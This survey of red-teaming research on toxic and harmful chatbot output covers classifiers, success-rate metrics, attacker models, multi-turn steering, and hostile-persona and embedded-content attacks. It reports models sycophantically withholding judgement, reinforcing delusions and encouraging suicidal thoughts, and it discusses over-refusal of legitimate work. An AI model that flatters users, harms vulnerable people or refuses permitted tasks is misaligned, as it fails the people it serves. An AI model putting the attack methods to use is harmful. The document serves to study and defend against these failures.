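# Types of toxic output found by red teaming, and the routes by which they arise

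## Toxicity, red teaming and the basic measures

Large language models are programs that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A small share of what they write is abusive. A model may insult the person using it, repeat a slur or make a threat, sometimes because the user asked for it and sometimes in answer to an ordinary question. Developers try to find such output before the public does through red teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that the fault can be measured and repaired. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

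### What counts as toxic

Researchers mostly take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored text for abuse since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person's identity.

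The definition is loose because it depends on how readers react, and readers differ. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so at least some toxicity keeps people around. The paper also points out that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training examples could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not it would drive anyone away. Hate speech is a separate category because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, so a model that calls a user an idiot is being toxic but not hateful.

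Harmful output includes toxicity, but also dangerous instructions, bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. A polite plan for robbing a bank is harmful but contains nothing rude. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by people to make a model misbehave, and the results ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical output. The literature often treats the two as the same. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists "Toxicity (or Harmfulness)" as a single measure, with killing a person and robbing a bank as its examples. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported percentage counts toxic output or harmful output.

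### Why a language model can produce toxic text

The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Developers run the model over billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. To write, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't penalize text for being abusive, so if abuse tends to follow a certain kind of opening in the training text, the model will give abuse some probability after similar openings.

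Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, measured how much toxic text was in the training data of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They ran Perspective API over the roughly eight million web documents in that data, and 4.3% scored 0.5 or more on its toxicity scale from 0 to 1, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. They then had GPT-2 write short passages without a prompt. A batch of 25 passages had a 33% chance of containing at least one that scored 0.5 or more, equivalent to about 1.6% of individual passages. A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia produced much less toxic text in the same kind of test.

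This is only a correlation between data and output, but *IF-GUIDE* (2025) adds an intervention. It traces which training tokens push a model towards toxicity and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model. Both explicit toxicity, which is visible in the words themselves, and implicit toxicity, which lies in the meaning, as in a stereotype, fell.

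Developers can also reduce toxicity considerably through further training. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, the chance of at least one toxic passage in a batch of 25 fell from 33% to 9%. But for 59% of openings that were themselves toxic, the retrained model still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, down from 88% before.

A later technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies what this training does inside a model when it is used to reduce toxicity. According to the summary in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), the internal components that promote toxic text were still there, and the training had added offsets across the network that bypass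 them. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report that, as a result, a little further training easily brings the toxicity back. One version of their test uses only ten toxic examples. They worked with two sizes of GPT-2 and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, all of them small and none trained as a chatbot. Their result is a good reason to suspect that large chatbots also retain some capacity for toxic output, but they did not test any.

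### A red-teaming test, step by step

Two models take part in the procedure that Perez and colleagues set out. The target model is the one under test, and the attacker model writes the inputs. Their target was a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also served as the attacker. The basic experiment ran like this:

1. The attacker model wrote half a million different questions, starting from a one-line prompt for a list of things to ask someone.
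2. The target model answered each question.
3. A classifier scored each answer for how likely it was to be offensive. This was a smaller model that the team had trained on conversations between people and chatbots.
4. The team counted the answers that the classifier judged offensive. There were 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

Many later systems add a loop in which, as Purpura and colleagues describe it, the attacker model receives the score, rewrites its input and tries again. People can also act as the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and try to make it produce something bad. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4. Workers were therefore rating their own attacks, and the rating covered harm in general.

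Most of those conversations lasted one to four turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Purpura and colleagues use "multi-turn" both for real conversations and for attacks that revise a single message over many attempts. In the second case, the target model's context need not include the earlier attempts, and the test is really a long series of one-turn conversations.

### Scores, thresholds and success rates

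A toxicity classifier gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. Researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7, and count everything above it as a failure. Perez and colleagues note that a lower threshold misses fewer toxic replies but raises more false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues complain that the choice is often arbitrary and that many papers never report it.

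Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.6 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a 60% probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and real collections are nothing like that. If 0.6 does mean a 60% chance in the half-toxic collection, the same score would mean a chance of about 3% in a collection where 2% of texts are toxic, assuming the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble the ones Jigsaw used.

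Gehman and colleagues checked the classifier against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 passages by GPT-2. This is decent support for comparing models scored in the same way, but much weaker support for claims about how much abuse a body of text contains, including the 4.3% above. Classifiers also make systematic mistakes. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts, but nobody can use it to score new text after that date.

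The usual summary of a red-teaming test is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs or conversations that produce an output judged toxic or unsafe. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} I(Q_i)$$

where $D$ is the set of test inputs, $|D|$ is their number, and $I(Q_i)$ equals 1 if input $Q_i$ succeeded and 0 if it did not. For the Gopher experiment that is 18,444 divided by 500,000, or 0.037.

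Nearly all the difficulty in using the formula is in determining $I$. Lin and colleagues found that some studies search the reply for stock phrases of apology or refusal, while others ask a language model to judge it. Searching for phrases can count an off-topic reply as a successful attack simply because it contains no apology or refusal.

The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive answer it drew, the rate against the same target rose from 3.7% to over 40%. The attacker had learned to repeat one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. The rate also depends on what is counted. When GPT-2 generates text without a prompt, 1.6% of passages are toxic, but 33% of batches of 25 contain at least one toxic passage. An attack success rate therefore depends on the combination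 of target, attacker, judge and threshold, and it is rarely safe to compare rates from different combinations.

### Perplexity

A red team may also want to know whether an input is something that could plausibly turn up in ordinary use. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular language model, and likely text has low perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ after the tokens before it,

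$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity can also be computed by multiplying the token probabilities together, taking the $N$-th root and then taking the reciprocal. For a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Replacing the last token with a bizarre one that has a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to about 28.

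Automated searches for toxic replies tend to drift into gibberish, which a simple filter can catch because its perplexity is high. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded their attacker model both for drawing out toxicity and for writing text to which the target model assigned high probability. Against GPT-2, their attacker's prompts had an average log perplexity of 3.1, the same as text from an attacker with no such training, while hostile prompts written by people averaged 4.4. If those are natural logarithms, the perplexities are around 22 and 85. Text with low perplexity can still be harmful, since a common insult is very likely in some contexts.

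### Pretrained models and chat models

Most of the figures so far come from pretrained models, which have been trained only to predict the next token and so continue whatever text they receive. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it, add another question or carry on as an angry forum thread would. A chat model has had further training. Chang and Bergen explain that it is usually trained on examples of good replies written by people, and then often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people would be likely to prefer. Developers use these stages to teach the model to refuse requests, among other things. The Gopher chatbot was an intermediate case, a pretrained model given a written introduction that cast it as an assistant.

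Ganguli and colleagues compared plain language models, models given a written introduction, and RLHF models at sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, scoring harmfulness in general. The written introduction gave no significant protection. The RLHF models, unlike the plain ones, became harder to attack as they grew. A toxicity rate from GPT-2 in 2020, or from the small chatbots of the same period, is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a chat model of 2026. These older results are more useful for showing how toxic text arises, since every chat model begins as a pretrained one.

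A chatbot might insult one user because he asked it to, and belittle another for asking how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. If the two replies had the same wording, a classifier that scores only the reply would give them the same score. The chatbot could have prevented the first insult by refusing the request, but it had no reason to refuse the question about the stain. Perez and colleagues found that the Gopher chatbot also gave offensive replies to innocent questions.

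## Four routes to a toxic reply, and the kinds of toxicity each produces

The wording of a toxic reply doesn't show how it arose, so a classification of routes has to start from what came before the reply. The routes differ mainly in whether a reader or classifier would notice harm in the input, whether the toxic reply comes at once or only after several turns, and whether the user was trying to get it.

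Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, but four routes are enough. A single message that openly asks for toxic output, or itself contains toxic text, is an overtly harmful prompt. A single message that looks harmless but draws a toxic reply is a harmless-looking prompt. Intent doesn't affect either label, because a red teamer and an innocent user can send exactly the same sentence. It matters more over several turns, because it shapes what the user writes next. In a steered conversation, the user wants a toxic or harmful reply and works toward it gradually. An unsteered conversation ends in such a reply even though nobody was seeking one. A long exchange in which every message is openly abusive counts as a series of overtly harmful prompts, not as a separate route.

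| Route | Is harm visible in the input? | When does the toxic reply come? | Did the user aim at it? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly harmful prompt | Yes | At once | Usually | A user asks for a rude poem about his brother's cooking, and the model writes it. |
| Harmless-looking prompt | No | At once | Sometimes | A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model calls him an idiot for not knowing. |
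| Steered conversation | Little at first, often more later | After several turns | Yes | A user wants the model to insult his neighbour's garden. He asks for a story about a street, then for a grumpy character, then for that character's opinion of a garden just like the neighbour's. |
| Unsteered conversation | Usually not | After several turns | No | A user grumbles about a flatmate who leaves dishes in the sink. The model takes her side a little more each time and ends by calling the flatmate worthless. |

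### Where the four routes come from

The routes combine two published schemes, neither of which has all four. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) fed forum posts to chatbots and sorted each pair of query and response into one of four cells, according to whether each side was toxic. They counted a Perspective API score of 0.5 or more as toxic. The two cells with a toxic response correspond to the overtly harmful prompt and the harmless-looking prompt.

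The four cells are easy to reproduce because sorting conversations into them doesn't require guessing the user's intent. For the same reason, they can't separate accidents from attacks. The cell for non-toxic queries with toxic responses includes both ordinary forum posts and queries from a model that Si and colleagues trained to provoke chatbots. Si and colleagues studied only single-turn conversations, so the cells don't cover toxic replies that emerge only after several turns.

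The distinctions of time and intent come from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studies persona drift, the movement of a model's internal state away from its trained assistant character. The paper describes three patterns behind this drift. A user may deliberately prompt for bad behaviour with a single jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a model's safety training. A user may slowly escalate over a long conversation. Or a conversation may go wrong because of its content, without anyone intending it. The jailbreak in the paper's case study openly casts the model as a broker of inside information, so it belongs with the overtly harmful prompts. The three patterns omit the single innocent question that draws an insult, which the four cells cover.

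Lu and colleagues drew these patterns from a few case studies in which a person or another model played the user. These show that each pattern can occur, but not how common each one is.

### Schemes that sort the reply or grade the request

An older classification starts from what the chatbot does. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, distinguish three effects:

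- In the instigator effect, the chatbot produces harmful content itself.
- In the yea-sayer effect, it agrees with a user's harmful statement or answers it inadequately. They named this one after ELIZA, an early chatbot that turned people's own words back on them.
- In the impostor effect, it gives unsafe advice where the user needs an expert.

In their example of the impostor effect, someone on a strong painkiller asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how many drinks are safe that evening. Siri sets an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concludes that drinking until ten is fine. The output is harmful but not toxic, since nothing in the exchange is rude.

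The instigator effect is also called the Tay effect, after Microsoft's chatbot. The name is slightly awkward because hostile users had provoked Tay. A chatbot that insults someone over a boiled egg is also an instigator, but it became one by a different route. The scheme is more useful for thinking about repairs. Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and modelling choices could fix instigation, but that a chatbot can avoid the other two effects only if it recognises the kind of situation it is in. They cite an experiment in which a chatbot trained on filtered data was less offensive but still responded badly to abusive users.

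In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) separate replies that are unsafe in any context from those that are unsafe only in certain contexts. For example, "I think so" is harmless by itself but racist as an answer to a racist generalisation. Three of the six kinds of context-dependent unsafe reply they list are toxic: offending the user indirectly, agreeing with a toxic statement, and expressing a biased opinion about a group. Two others, ignoring signs that a user is in danger and giving medical advice without being qualified to, are harmful but need not be rude. The sixth, taking sides on a sensitive topic such as politics, may be neither harmful nor rude. They left it out of their dataset because people and cultures differ so much about which topics are sensitive.

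The DiaSafety dataset has about 11,000 pairs of context and reply, and its two rounds of annotation provide a practical test for context-dependence. Annotators first judged whether each reply was unsafe on its own. Only the replies judged safe went to a second round, in which annotators also saw the context. A reply labeled unsafe in the second round was therefore unsafe only in combination with its context.

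Developers now also grade the request. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test suite for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with every user turn graded on a four-level scale. The table lists the grades and how often Beam behaved as the suite requires.

| Grade of the user's turn | Required behaviour | Beam's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer or ask for clarification | 87.7% |
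| Grey area, but harmless | Answer or ask for clarification | 70.8% |
| Grey area, but harmful | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

These rates cover harmful output in 15 categories, from weapons to fraud, and a language model classified the replies. Beam refused or redirected 89.5% of the harmful requests in the hate speech and harassment category. Beam does worst in the two grey grades, where a yes-or-no judgement of visible harm would also be most arbitrary.

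The suite covers some routes much better than others. A model passes a harmless question by attempting an answer, so an insulting answer would also pass. Every multi-turn conversation in the suite contains at least one harmful request, so the suite doesn't test whether harmless messages alone can lead to a toxic reply. It is a good test of overtly harmful prompts, steered conversations and over-refusal (refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one).

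### Explicit and implicit toxicity

The reply needs to be labelled separately from the route, because one route can lead to several kinds of toxic text. Explicit toxicity is the easiest kind to recognise. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit comments, reply to 2,000 Reddit threads. Crowdworkers labelled the replies, and most of the offensive ones attacked a person or group directly.

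A direct attack need not contain a swear word. The team checked the offensive replies against a list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained one, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which seems to have reduced offensive vocabulary more than insults. DialoGPT gave fewer offensive replies than GPT-3, 179 compared with 389, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the filtering.

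Both harmless-looking and hostile prompts can lead to explicitly toxic replies. Si and colleagues give examples of queries that scored below 0.1 for toxicity but drew replies that scored above 0.8.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, describe implicit toxicity as working through euphemism, sarcasm or metaphor, or through knowledge that the reader brings to the text. *When to Invoke* (2026) adds coded language, stereotypes and insinuation in its account of implicit hate speech. The most detailed list is in *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxicity detection in French. It includes:

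- apparently neutral remarks that convey condescension
- coded terms that only an in-group understands
- hateful proposals in the form of polite concern
- prejudice with a show of scientific rigour
- hateful jokes with no clear sign of satire.

The same list distinguishes quoting abuse with approval from quoting it without, so an identical offensive sentence can make one text toxic and not another.

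The kind of prompt is a poor guide to whether the toxicity will be explicit or implicit. Implicit toxicity can come from an open request as well as from a disguised or innocent prompt. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for toxic replies without offensive words. Human annotators judged more than half of the replies toxic, and each of five classifiers missed more than half of those. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that standard classifiers do worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. Innocent prompts produced non-explicit toxicity in work by Hardy and colleagues, whose attacker model looks for likely-sounding prompts. They drew it from the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary Reddit conversation.

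### Agreement and combined toxicity

A reply can agree with a toxic user in two polite words. Baheti and colleagues found that DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Reddit users in the same threads showed a larger gap, agreeing with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. The team suspects that people reply to offensive comments mostly when they agree with them, so the threads used to train models contain a lot of agreement.

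The study assumes that agreeing with an offensive comment is toxic, and its annotators mostly shared this view, marking 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive themselves. They were much less consistent about which chatbot replies expressed agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the stance of those replies was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. The difference between offensive and safe comments is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

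Newer chat models tend to agree with users less openly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model first judged the post as a story about someone else, then replied to the same text as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it left that judgement out of its reply to the user in 27.7% (Claude) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. In one example, a narrator on jury duty hid the fact that he knew the defendant, then pushed for a conviction. The model called this highly unethical in a third party, but told the user only that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

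Telling the model that the user was lonely or distressed generally made this worse, often because the model avoided taking a position. Li and colleagues measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, not toxicity. A non-committal reply is not toxic, but in response to a harmful statement it would still count as a yea-sayer effect, since that category includes inadequate answers to such statements. A red team that looks only for open agreement with toxic users could easily miss these replies.

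With agreement, the user's message is already toxic, so a filter on the input has a chance of catching it. Combined toxicity is harder to catch because the prompt and the reply are each acceptable alone. If $T(x)$ is a classifier's score for text $x$, $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reply and $\tau$ is the threshold, the case is

$$T(p) < \tau, \qquad T(r) < \tau, \qquad T(p + r) \geq \tau$$

where $p + r$ is the two texts joined together. One of the examples from Sun and colleagues fits the idea. A user mentions a flight over Cape Verde, and the chatbot bets that the people there are pretty lazy. The user's remark is small talk and the reply names no group, but together they make a slur on a nation.

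Hardy and colleagues rewarded their attacker model for the toxicity of the prompt and reply together, as well as for the toxicity of the reply alone. The combined score does not isolate cases where only the combination is toxic, since one toxic half can raise it. They also note that Detoxify, the classifier they used, does not account for context, so it may miss a stereotype like the one about Cape Verde even when it scores the prompt and reply together.

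Most of the evidence on longer conversations is about harmful output. In the unsteered conversations that Lu and colleagues describe, models reinforced delusions, supported a user's withdrawal from other people and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The replies were often affectionate, and a toxicity classifier could well give them low scores. Research on steered conversations also tends to use broad lists of harmful requests. For instance, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 harmful behaviours from two standard benchmarks. Neither study gives a rate for insults or hate speech alone.

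### Where the borders blur

Nobody can observe a user's intent directly, so the TRACE defence has the model write out a benign and an adversarial reading of the conversation and score each for plausibility from 1 to 10. The model then rates the whole conversation on a five-level scale: benign, sensitive but benign, moving in a harmful direction, a disguised request for harm, or overtly harmful. When a conversation is moving in a harmful direction, the model is meant to answer cautiously instead of refusing. Miah and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the training conversations, so even the "correct" levels are a model's inferences about what the user wanted.

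Some users push hard for something other than harm. In one of the simulated conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, the user keeps insisting that the model is conscious, and the model eventually calls the user a pioneer and dismisses the family's worries. The conversation counts as unsteered because the user is pushing for agreement rather than a harmful reply, though someone who saw only the transcript could reasonably disagree.

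Visible harm is also a matter of degree. One of the "non-toxic" queries in *Why So Toxic?* asks the chatbot why it hates a particular country. The question is mild but not neutral, since it takes the hatred for granted, and calling it harmless overstates the user's innocence. Perspective API scored it 0.463, just under the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the exchange would move to the cell for toxic queries. Three of the researchers labelled 950 queries and responses by hand, and their labels matched the classifier's 92.9% of the time. This suggests that the classifier handles clear cases well, but it gives little information about the few near the threshold.

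The answer can also change as a conversation goes on. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examines models' internal activity during steered conversations and finds that harmful conversations become easier to tell from harmless ones in the middle and late turns. Removing the earlier turns generally made them harder to tell apart. The paper suggests that later messages may simply be more explicit. If so, a steered conversation can start with a harmless-looking prompt and end with an overtly harmful one, and sorting it by its last message would put it in the wrong row of the table.

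Someone who sends an overtly harmful prompt may not want a toxic reply. For example, a forum moderator might paste in an abusive comment and ask for a translation, or a user might swear at the chatbot because it lost his work.

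## Prompts that openly ask for or contain toxic text

An overtly harmful prompt contains, in a single message, all the information a model needs to refuse it. Safety training concentrates on this case, and developers can test it easily by sending a fixed list of bad requests and counting the refusals. Deciding which requests are bad is harder, because a moderator, a novelist and a bully may all ask for nearly the same text.

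### How a model comes to refuse or comply

A chat model will refuse to produce toxic text only if the prompt makes the harm visible, either by asking for it or by including it, as when a user pastes in a hateful post. The model must also recognize that the text is hateful. Even then, it may still comply, because the same training that teaches it to refuse also gives it a strong tendency to do what users ask.

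Ganguli and colleagues ran into this conflict when they built their RLHF models. They first trained a preference model to score replies, using people's choices between pairs of replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that scored highly. A chatbot can be harmless by refusing everything, so the team trained the preference model on judgements of helpfulness as well as harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to boil an egg should therefore score badly, while a refusal to write a racist joke should score well. A request for a rude limerick about the user's boss falls between these cases, and whether the chatbot refuses it probably depends on which examples the training included.

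A model can fail because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. An experiment by Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, partly separates the two. They asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, then repeated the request with an added instruction to check the text for safety first. Two people judged each reply. The added instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations from 100% to 27.7%, and the rates of the other five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, to below 5%. Each model's safety verdict also matched its subsequent behavior in more than 93.5% of cases.

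Chu and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise hateful text but often didn't unless told to check for it. That is probably right for these models, which are all now old. But an instruction to check for safety also implies that refusing is acceptable, so it may have made the models more willing to refuse as well as better at recognising hateful text.

### What human red teams obtained in 2022

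The 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected are the main early record of people trying to get bad output from chatbots. The collection mixes open requests with less direct attacks, since the team told workers to be creative and avoid obvious profanity, and many attacks ran over several turns. Still, many workers asked outright for bad output. The team paid most workers per batch of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one request for an insulting term, changing only the target and the first letter. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

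Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attacks by subject. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech and offensive language, incitement to violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Of these, attacks aimed at lying and cheating succeeded relatively often, which the team attributed to their subtlety. Attackers often sought offensive language, but across the whole collection, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to work better. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and the models invented some of the addresses they supplied.

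The study compared four types of model: the plain model, the model with a written introduction, the RLHF model and one that used rejection sampling. The last generated 16 replies to each message, ranked them with the preference model and showed the worker only the two least harmful. If each reply had an even chance of being harmful, a worker who saw two at random would see at least one harmful reply 75% of the time. If a perfect scorer picked the best two of 16, that would fall to about 0.03%, because at least 15 of the 16 would have to be harmful. The actual gain was smaller, since real scorers make mistakes and replies to the same message resemble each other, but rejection sampling was still the hardest type to attack overall. The team's impression was that this was largely because its replies were evasive.

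The study's best-known result, that only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, depends on the measure. Workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The trend appears in the harmlessness score, which came from the preference model. Because the RLHF models had been trained to get high scores from a preference model, some of the improvement could be higher scores without less harmful output.

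The workers' ratings are not a reliable alternative. Three reviewers reread the 1,000 transcripts, and their agreement with each other and with the original worker was measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. The result about size is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent citation suggests.

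### Requests for insults among ordinary instructions

Red teamers try to elicit toxic output, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often it occurs in everyday use. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to score 52,002 GPT-4 responses from a public dataset of instruction-response pairs built to imitate ordinary use of ChatGPT. Only 13 responses, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5.

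The 13 prompts fell into two types. Some asked outright for abuse, such as an insult or an aggressive conversation between two people. Others were questions about language that contained a sensitive word, such as a request for a better word than "stupid". The second type is hardly toxic, since a helpful answer has to discuss the word. The paper gives no count for each type, so the number of abusive responses could be well under 13.

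Average toxicity scores were very low for all seven kinds of task. Creative writing had the highest, at 0.036, compared with 0.018 for coding questions. The toxicity of the prompt was a poor predictor of the toxicity of the response. The correlation between the two scores was 0.335, so one accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote 20 prompts that each asked for an insult using some literary device. GPT-4 consistently complied, and its responses had an average score of 0.478, slightly below the usual threshold of 0.5. When the team added an identifiable group, such as a nationality, the model refused.

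So the model could evidently recognise a request for abuse, and had learned to refuse hate speech but not toxicity in general. This doesn't seem to be a failure of safety training, since an insult aimed at nobody in particular does little damage and a comedy writer might have a use for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user could easily direct one of these insults at a group by hand. Still, a red team that counts every response above a toxicity threshold as a failure will include some replies that the developer intended.

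### Toxic text inside a harmless task

Prompts that include toxic text show most clearly that a request's wording may not reveal the user's intent. A moderator who needs a threat translated may send the same request as someone who wants to pass the threat on to a new victim.

For their main experiment, Chu and colleagues had a model without safety training write harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. They kept the 1,357 texts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They combined each text with each of nine tasks and gave every combination to nine models, then used the same classifier to judge the 12,213 replies from each model. The rates below are averages over the nine models and count harmful output, not toxicity.

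| Task | Main source of the content | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | The user's text | 51.2% |
| Summarise | The user's text | 40.0% |
| Polish | The user's text | 31.9% |
| Explain | Both | 35.2% |
| Write a story | Both | 32.5% |
| Extend | Both | 26.8% |
| Disseminate | The model's own knowledge | 14.5% |
| Write in the same style | The model's own knowledge | 9.5% |
| Write on the same topic | The model's own knowledge | 7.1% |

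The models passed on harmful text much more often than they composed it. They complied least often when asked to write posts about an invented ethnic group on the topic of the supplied text. Chu and colleagues class this task as harmless, but with a hateful text attached it comes close to an open request for hate speech, which may explain the low rate.

They suggest that the training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 500 entries from the largest public collection of human-feedback data, they found nothing resembling a translation task. The collection includes the attacks from Ganguli and colleagues' study, in which workers tried to make a chatbot misbehave and had little reason to ask it to translate. A model trained on such examples would learn to refuse harmful tasks but would learn little about handling harmful text in tasks like translation.

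Hateful texts drew the fewest harmful replies of any category, averaging 0.88 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.76 for harassment and 4.81 for graphic violence. For GPT-5.2, the averages were 1.38 for hate, 3.08 for harassment and 4.57 for harassment with threats. Models may still translate hateful text despite the low average, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did every time in the earlier experiment. A model that translates every hateful text and refuses the other eight tasks would score 1.

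The 51.2% rate for translation mostly measures how often the models did the job, since an accurate translation of a hateful text will usually be hateful too. Chu and colleagues think a model should stop when it meets harmful material, and they cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse work that could harm the public interest. That standard makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, because the translation gives readers an ability they lacked, but it fits abuse less well. A moderator may need an insult translated before she can remove it, and historians, courts and researchers also use accurate translations of hateful text. The experiment can't distinguish these users from malicious ones, because it gives the model only the text and the task.

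The same doubt affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in 35.5% of cases and the much older GPT-4 Turbo in 21.7%. Chu and colleagues treat this as a decline in safety, but the figures fit a decline in unnecessary refusals equally well. Asking a model to extend a hateful text is a better test than asking it to translate one, because the model has to add material of its own, which few legitimate users would need.

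A novelist who wants an abusive character presents a similar problem, except that the model writes the abuse itself. The wording of the reply does little to distinguish fiction from abuse written for its own sake, because a convincing bully has to use a bully's language. A classifier that scores only the reply will treat the character's lines as the model's own. The request usually contains some evidence of purpose, such as a plot or a scene, but a user who only wants the abuse can supply that too. Prompts that assign the model itself a hostile persona exploit this difficulty in telling a request for fiction from a request for abuse.

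### How current models answer direct requests

Laboratories now publish their own results for direct requests with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A reply passes if it doesn't help with the requested harm. Fable 5.1 passed 94.67% of the time when it received the message alone, and 99.53% of the time with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, claude.ai. It refused almost no harmless requests on the same subjects (0% without the instructions and 0.34% with them), so it didn't reach these rates by refusing too much.

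The instructions made a marked difference, unlike the written introduction tested in 2022, which gave Ganguli and colleagues' models no significant protection. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the older introduction consisted of 14 sample conversations for a model that had learned only to continue text, while Fable 5.1 has had extensive training in following instructions. The training that makes a model follow a user's bad request also makes it follow a developer's rule against such requests.

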